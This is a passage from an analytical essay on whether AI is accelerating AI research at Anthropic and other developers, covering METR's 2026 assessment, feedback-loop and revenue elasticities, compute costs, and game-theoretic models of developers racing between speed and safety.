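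People are also poor judges of their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to discount surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

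METR (2026) found a similar warning sign in its newer survey. Technical workers said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. If the best models gained about 15 ECI points over that year, the rise from 1.3 to 2 amounts to 3% per point, a third of the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues.

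Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributed per day, and the company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may well be false when writing code takes almost no effort.

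Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability, without using productivity reports. If a developer spends its research budget well, this response equals the share of the budget spent on running AI for research, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ that measures how well a smarter model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Estimates of $\gamma$ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI would need to take up half of the research budget for the response to reach 0.15.

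OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The initial share was therefore at most 1%, which would imply a response of at most about 0.003 by this method. This is far below 0.09, so either companies were spending much too little on AI for research, or the survey answers were much too high, or both. The hundredfold rise suggests that the response is increasing. Cunningham and colleagues agree that it probably is, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

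### METR's study inside Anthropic

Most of these problems come from having to estimate from outside. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They saw scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

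The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, the researchers estimate that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR had not expected this acceleration. It reasoned that because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, a marked acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, AI raised the pace from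 roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate. The researchers think other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's figures had been moving in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

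In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The company was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and it said the overall factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

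Anthropic's safety policy treats the factor of two as a threshold, beyond which the company has committed to stronger security and monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged in a later filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed this threshold, according to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has promised a report with the company's own analysis. He defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

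### How well the evidence supports the doubling

The estimated speed-up depends on which models and dates are compared. Lorica reports values from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

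A single strong model can also greatly affect the estimated acceleration. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores and tried different dates for the change of slope. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares the results. When the slope changes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6, the factor is 4.28, because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher.

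The philosopher Toby Ord attributes that jump to the much larger training run that produced Mythos, since such runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for this, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez presents both Ord's argument and a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. The reply is fair, but it means that nobody outside can check whether the stronger evidence resolves Ord's objection. METR's finding on compute does not settle the matter, since total compute can grow at its usual rate over a year while one model uses an unusually large share.

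New techniques can speed up progress without AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Human researchers developed that technique largely without the help of today's agents. So an acceleration in capabilities is weak evidence for the research loop unless something else connects it to AI assistance.

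At Anthropic, the timing links the acceleration to Claude's coding ability to some extent. The acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff also describe working differently, and one told METR that the team had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see what worked.

Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of the company's research work that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. The index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that quarter instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.3 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from help with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff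 likewise told METR that assistance matters more than autonomous research for now.

Staff surveys provide much less evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The Mythos Preview survey had reported only a fourfold gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

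Even these answers do not imply a strong enough loop under the baseline values. Reported productivity tripled, from a fourfold gain in April to a twelvefold gain in October. At 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen about 14 points in that time. If the two surveys measured the same thing, productivity rose about 8% per index point. That is about half of the necessary 15%, although it would just pass the 7% threshold for tenfold algorithmic progress.

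Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objected in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks looked flat. Those results could be compatible with faster growth in test scores, because tests mostly use tasks with easily checked answers. METR acknowledges the same limitation in its own estimate and adds that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive. But it also notes that test scores have sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

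The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, and the published data support a factor of 1.4 about as well as 1.9. The 80% attributed to AI is more doubtful because it rests mostly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Why a doubled pace is not a self-sustaining one

A doubled pace of progress does not imply a loop gain above 1. The pace compares this year's progress with past progress while staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing, as they have at Anthropic. Whether the loop gain exceeds 1 depends on what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

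By a rough calculation, algorithmic progress would have had to become about three times as fast to produce the acceleration, if compute kept growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. With their factor of 6.5, that growth adds about 10 ECI points a year, and threefold algorithmic progress adds another 7. The total of 17 is close to the 15.5 that Anthropic measured before the acceleration. If the total rises to 1.9 times as much, or about 32 points, while compute still adds 10, algorithms have to add about 22 instead of 7.

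If research effort did triple at once because staff began using capable coding agents, and the loop gain stayed at 0.585, algorithmic progress would at first be three times as fast as before. It would slow to 1.7 times the old rate after one year and 1.4 times after two, as further improvements became harder to find. This calculation makes the simple assumption that past discoveries have no direct effect on new ones. Averaged over the first year, the capability index would rise about 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's interval includes that value, so a loop well below the threshold could have produced a year like the one METR measured.

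With a gain above 1, the pace would keep rising instead. Whether it rises after the first year is therefore more informative than its average so far. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because of evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further. If those rates drive overall capability and continue to increase, the increases would be better evidence of strong feedback than the figure of 1.9.

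AI's contribution also has two parts that METR's published numbers do not separate. Research can go faster because the models are better, or because the company runs many more copies of them. Only the improvement in the models belongs to the research loop, because the extra copies need chips, which count as an outside input and have to be paid for. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of compute for coding agents suggests that the number of copies has grown very fast. A speed-up from moving chips to AI research assistants ends when there are no more chips to move, unless the company can buy more.

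Anthropic's line at a factor of two does not match the threshold either. A company could double its pace through a one-time change and then slow down again. Another company, with a gain slightly above 1, might notice almost no difference for some time because its growth rate would rise only gradually.

### The revenue loop

To the research loop, Cunningham and colleagues add what they call economic feedback loops, which run through money. With $Y$ for output and $G$ for the gain of the research loop, growth accelerates by itself if

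$$G + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} > 1$$

In the second term, money buys training compute ($T$) or greater use generates data ($D$), and either raises capability without better algorithms. In the third, money buys compute for experiments ($E$) and for running AI researchers ($K$), which leads to better algorithms. Output can mean that of the whole economy or the revenue of one company. The paper treats it as self-evident that the loop already operates within companies.

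The most important new unknown is $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$, the response of revenue to capability. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has observed that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which implies a value of ln 10 / 15, or about 0.15. Multiplying this by 6.5, the effect of training compute on capability, gives a gain of almost exactly 1, before counting data, research compute or the research loop.

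The other terms would take the total far above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds of research spending and the return to research is 1, the third term adds 6.5 × 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.65. Including the research loop's 0.585, the total is about 2.2. That would mean AI progress was already strongly accelerating itself, several times more than any direct measurement supports.

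Capability and revenue both grew over the years the estimate covers, but revenue also grows for other reasons. Customers take time to learn what a model can do, rewrite their procedures and sign contracts, so revenue would keep rising for a while even if capability stopped improving. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's only three- to fourfold. The two companies' models have improved at broadly similar rates. If both gained about 15 points a year, OpenAI's revenue would imply a response of about 0.08 and a training-compute gain of about 0.5, half the result for Anthropic. Anthropic may also have taken some of its revenue from rivals, in which case that revenue bought more chips for Anthropic but did not increase the total number bought.

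The combined revenue of leading developers seems to be accelerating. Todd puts its growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But a group's growth rate can rise even if no member speeds up, because the fastest-growing member becomes a larger part of the group. These figures therefore can't show that each additional point of capability has begun to bring in more money.

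### From revenue to chips

The equation assumes that 1% more output brings 1% more investment in each kind of compute. This assumption can be checked against the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The revenue figures and cost shares in the table come from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the filing. The last column is revenue multiplied by cost share.

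| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost as a share of revenue | Implied cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% | $0.4 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% | $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

Between 2023 and 2025, revenue grew about 112-fold and compute cost about 17-fold. On logarithmic scales, each 1% increase in revenue accompanied a 0.6% increase in compute cost. From 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue grew sevenfold and compute cost twofold at annual rates, which lowers the figure to about 0.4. If the link from revenue to compute cost is 0.4 instead of 1, the training-compute loop has a gain of about 0.4 even if revenue's response to capability is 0.15.

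These costs are for chips that Anthropic has already used, most of them ordered long before. Its commitments for future computing are much larger. Huxiu puts them at over $530 billion for computing services and leases in the next eight to ten years, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. Either figure is many times the company's current revenue, so the link may be slow rather than weak. It will take years to tell, because the chips can't be delivered until new data centres are built.

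Investors pay for much of this because they expect future returns. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares and another $26 billion through a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is more than six times the company's revenue for the first half of the year. Its first quarterly operating profit, made between April and June, was $974 million, so it could not have raised such a sum from its own business.

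Investor funding makes the loop faster than revenue alone would, because a demonstration of a better model can raise money long before customers pay for it. The loop can also break more suddenly, because funding could fall if investors came to doubt future profits, even while capability and revenue were still rising. An elasticity estimated from revenue would miss both effects, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how a developer's cost of raising money responds to a change in capability.

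More money also matters less when a company already has plenty. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its history and still held $131 billion. A company with that much unspent is probably limited more by chips and buildings than by cash, at least in the short run. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which he expects to be temporary.

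### What could run short

Every elasticity in these equations can fall when one input grows more slowly than the others. Cunningham and colleagues describe possible shortages of human labour, data and several kinds of compute. Their argument depends on how well plentiful inputs can replace a scarce one.

Human labour becomes a bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research. If a fifth of the work still needs a person and takes as long as before, research can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The part most likely to remain is judgement about which experiments are worth doing, which researchers call taste. But models have improved at this too. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made a better research decision than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. The test covers individual choices, and choosing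 what to work on for a year may be much harder.

A team that can try ten ideas instead of one needs chips for all ten, so cheap AI labour may simply lengthen the wait for experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace this compute, but their price data were too limited to settle the question. Progress may also depend on growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved faster at large scale than at small scale. If many improvements work only in very large models, better algorithms would stop arriving when training runs stopped growing. Estimates of algorithmic progress from a period of fast compute growth would then overstate what research could do alone.

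The role of data is more disputed. Millidge (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, part of the recent progress could not be repeated, because developers can clean up their pretraining data only once. They can keep building practice tasks for later stages of training, though, and AI can help build them. Ho and colleagues (2024), by contrast, find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less as algorithms improved.

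Power affects all the compute terms, because a developer cannot use a chip without electricity and somewhere to put it. In the United States, local opposition is part of this limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of $85 billion in data centre projects cancelled over three years. This is modest compared with the commitments of a single company like Anthropic, but sites and grid connections take years to replace, and the largest developers compete for the same ones. A small company can buy more chips without raising their price, but when the whole industry spends more, part of the increase goes into higher prices instead of more computing.

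METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no convincing evidence that any of them would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. METR is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Anthropic's compute supply is also still growing, so the finding does not rule out a research loop that would fade without that growth. The 12-month window excludes most of the period in which shortages of power and new data centres would take effect.

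## How rivalry changes the choice between speed and safety

The research and revenue loops would operate even if only one company developed AI. A company with rivals also has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. Most work on that decision uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In 2026, researchers also ran an experiment in which people acted as competing companies.

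### A race decided by capability and caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five variables:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
- $\mu$ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- $s$ is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
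- $e$ is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability $c$ minus its level of precautions $s$, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity is the model's closest equivalent to competitive pressure.

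Suppose that every team knows all the capabilities, that enmity is 1, and that the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.7. So the leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. If $\Delta$ is the gap in capability, the runner-up can win only with safety just below $s-\Delta$, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Losing gives it $(1-e)s$. The two payoffs are equal when

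$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and this is the level the leader chooses, unless the gap is larger than $e$, in which case it can afford complete safety. Here the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

The average risk depends on how close the two best teams usually are. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the gap averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two competitors and 83% with five. More generally, as long as $\mu$ is no greater than $e$,

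$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

In this range, the elasticity of average safety with respect to enmity is −1, so 1% more enmity makes the winner's AI about 1% less safe. That is a possible value for how strongly competitive pressure affects safety effort, but it follows from the model's assumption that each unit of safety always lowers the score by one unit. When capability matters more, the elasticity is closer to zero.

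Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=2$ | 5 teams, $\mu=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

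Knowing more makes the race more dangerous or leaves the danger unchanged, because a leader who can see that a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. The last row is probably closest to AI developers' situation because they publish benchmark scores, although they usually keep those of unreleased models private.

Adding competitors sometimes lowers the risk. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Under those conditions, only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

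Enmity raises the risk in every version of the model, so sharing the prize should lower the risk. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by all the teams to donate a fraction $\tau$ of any enormous profits to good causes. This multiplies enmity by $(1-\tau)/(1-\tau e_{wc})$, where $e_{wc}$ measures how much the teams dislike the causes that receive the money. If they pledge half and $e_{wc}$ is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With two teams and a $\mu$ of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. The promise would be hard to enforce, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

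### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Real developers can also devote money, staff and chips to speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. The firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first. Safety work lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays the AGI's arrival.

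When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms have 50 units each and spend 60% on speed. The industry spends 60 units on speed, and whichever firm wins has spent 20 on safety. If five firms have 20 units each and spend 80% on speed, the industry spends 80 units on speed and the winner has spent 4 on safety. The winner spends less on safety both because it has fewer resources and because it devotes a smaller share of them to safety.

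Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

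For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, building AGI has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so no firm would build it alone. But if four others are already racing, a firm that stays out still faces the 40% risk and can expect −80. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −68, so it joins. All five firms would be better off if none of them raced, because each would then get zero.

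The shared expected loss of 80 appears on both sides of the firm's comparison, so it cannot affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a general form of this result, in which the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. But the losses cancel exactly only if joining adds nothing to the risk. If the fifth firm raised the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 43%, it would still join if the loss from a catastrophe were 200, but not if it were 2,000.

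### What this means for limits on compute

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also lower the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but raise it if the number is above. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI uses part of the extra resources to protect that gain, while a firm racing only because others are uses them to get ahead.

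A cap on chips limits each firm's resources, particularly for developers with more cash than they can turn into computing power. In this model, a cap would delay AGI regardless of the number of firms. With many firms, it would also make AGI safer on arrival, but with few it would make AGI less safe, because each firm would have less to spend on safety. A cap could also change the number of firms. If it held back only the largest developers and their chips went to newcomers, the industry would become more fragmented and riskier. If it drove small developers to merge or leave, the risk would fall. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability.

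Whether the industry is now above or below the critical size depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much safety their spending buys. Outsiders have no reliable figures for any of these. Delaying AGI may also have benefits that the chance of catastrophe on its arrival does not reflect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research on systems at each level of capability. If university and government researchers made good use of the extra time a compute cap gave them, the cap could reduce the total danger even though each developer spent less on safety.

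### Three parts of the incentive to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from rivalry. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each company puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety, and the rest into serving customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

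A month's delay is worthwhile for a company only if it lowers the catastrophe hazard by more than some minimum, which Gan calls the hurdle. With $N$ companies, a monthly discount rate $r$, a sensitivity $\kappa$ of the commercial prize to arrival dates, and the prize making up a share $\pi$ of what the industry stands to gain, the hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

A company that arrives a month later loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. If it slows down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three companies slowed. The hazard reduction from a joint delay therefore has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a company will accept its own month of delay.

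This figure has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Size per month |
| --- | --- |
| Discounting | 0.25% |
| Harm to others that the company ignores | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5% |

Under a rule that binds all the companies, none can gain on a rival by speeding up, so discounting is the only remaining reason to avoid delay. Racing companies therefore need 33 times as much risk reduction to justify a month of delay as they would under the rule.

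The contest seems to matter most here, though the effect of removing it depends on the order in which the changes are made. The table shows the results for Gan's calibration. The takeoff time for companies that count the full harm comes from applying his arrival formula.

| Situation | Compute share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
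| Racing, but each counts the full harm of its own research | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each still ignores harm to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Ending the contest while companies still ignore harm to others closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Ending it after they already count the full harm closes only 39%. The order matters because ignoring harm to others multiplies every other reason to hurry, including the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%, and ignored harm accounts for the larger share.

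Gan's results also show how development speed responds to competitive pressure. If arrival dates matter half as much for the prize, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 29.4 months, an elasticity of about 0.7. If they matter twice as much, it shortens only to 14.6 months, an elasticity of about 0.3, because the companies have no more compute to move into research. A single elasticity for this link would therefore be misleading when pressure changes a lot.

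### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures, assumes others, and adjusts the rest to fit, so these sizes are not measurements of real companies.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures example |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures example |
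| Compute share for research when racing | 50% | Assumed |
| Compute share for safety | 5% | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's possible gain | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Assumed |
| Sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates | 0.075 a month | Fitted so that racing companies choose 50% |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk to 40% |

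The contest's 7.5% is therefore a remainder. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into research, finds that discounting and ignored harm are not enough to explain this, and attributes the rest to the contest. He acknowledges that the contest's share of the hurdle largely follows from this assumption. That share would also include any other motive for hurrying, such as a founder's non-financial wish to be first.

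The fit also fails in some plausible cases. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes 50% the best choice for all three companies. In a very short takeoff, speed itself has a safety benefit because companies spend fewer months exposed to dangerous systems.

Companies can put more effort into safety without slowing the race. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing companies would increase their research share to 75%, all that remained. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the voluntary accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not the pace of development.

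The number of companies has a large effect in Gan's calibration. Two racing companies would put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would put in the maximum of 95% and face an 81% chance. Gan gives every added company its own compute instead of dividing a fixed pool, so his result does not depend on the mechanism that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

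Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule would, because no company could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals. The catastrophe he considers is a loss of control over AI, so he does not count the extra capacity for misuse that full publication could create.

### When one developer's restraint slows the others

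Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, depends on the risk of disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Suppose two developers have an enmity of 1, joint restraint is safe and gives each an even chance of the prize, and a developer that races alone always wins unless there is a disaster. The table shows one developer's expected payoff at two probabilities of disaster, each assumed for simplicity to be the same whether one side races or both do.

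| Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race, with a 30% chance of disaster | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Race, with a 60% chance of disaster | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At 30%, racing is better in both columns, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, a developer prefers to hold back if its rival does, so joint restraint would hold once both sides trusted it. The threshold between these cases is 50% when enmity is 1. It falls to 25% when enmity is 0.5, because lower enmity makes sharing the future with a successful rival less bad.

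*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the view that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because the losing side could not retaliate against a side that won in secret. This corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the table. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, enmity is lower and mutual restraint can hold at a lower chance of doom.

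*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar change as a race goes on. In its model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good, and the more advanced technology determines the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly chance of disaster exceeds the percentage gain in profits, the firm would like to stop, provided its rival stops too.

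If both firms can see each other stop immediately, neither goes past that point. If they learn of a stop only after a very long delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. Faster monitoring shortens the average overshoot roughly in proportion to the delay, but it can also make it harder for the firms to stop at the same time, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has less to lose by waiting for the rival to go first. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

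*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down, or pause and restart, while safety research advances. In one equilibrium, the follower races at full speed while the leader goes a limited distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. Under some assumptions about risk, however, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can. Better safety research therefore would not guarantee that developers pace themselves.

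According to UChicago Harris, if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should also slow down, which can leave all of them better off. Gan is less optimistic about small changes. When the companies in his model are almost level, rivals slow down in response to one company's restraint only if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times what each company keeps regardless of who wins (3 times with three companies, 15 times with five). If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

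A large cut by one of three companies slows the others. If one lowers its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule, so one company would make most of the sacrifice for a modest gain in safety.

### An experiment with human players

None of these models uses parameters estimated from how people or companies respond to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round, as follows.

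| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further received 100 points, or 50 if the two tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

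The prize gives players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Two players who chose Safe in all nine rounds would tie with 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, and could expect about 99 points even in the group with the 90% maximum risk. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. The group with the lowest risk therefore faced no dilemma, because mutual Unsafe play yielded slightly more points than mutual Safe play.

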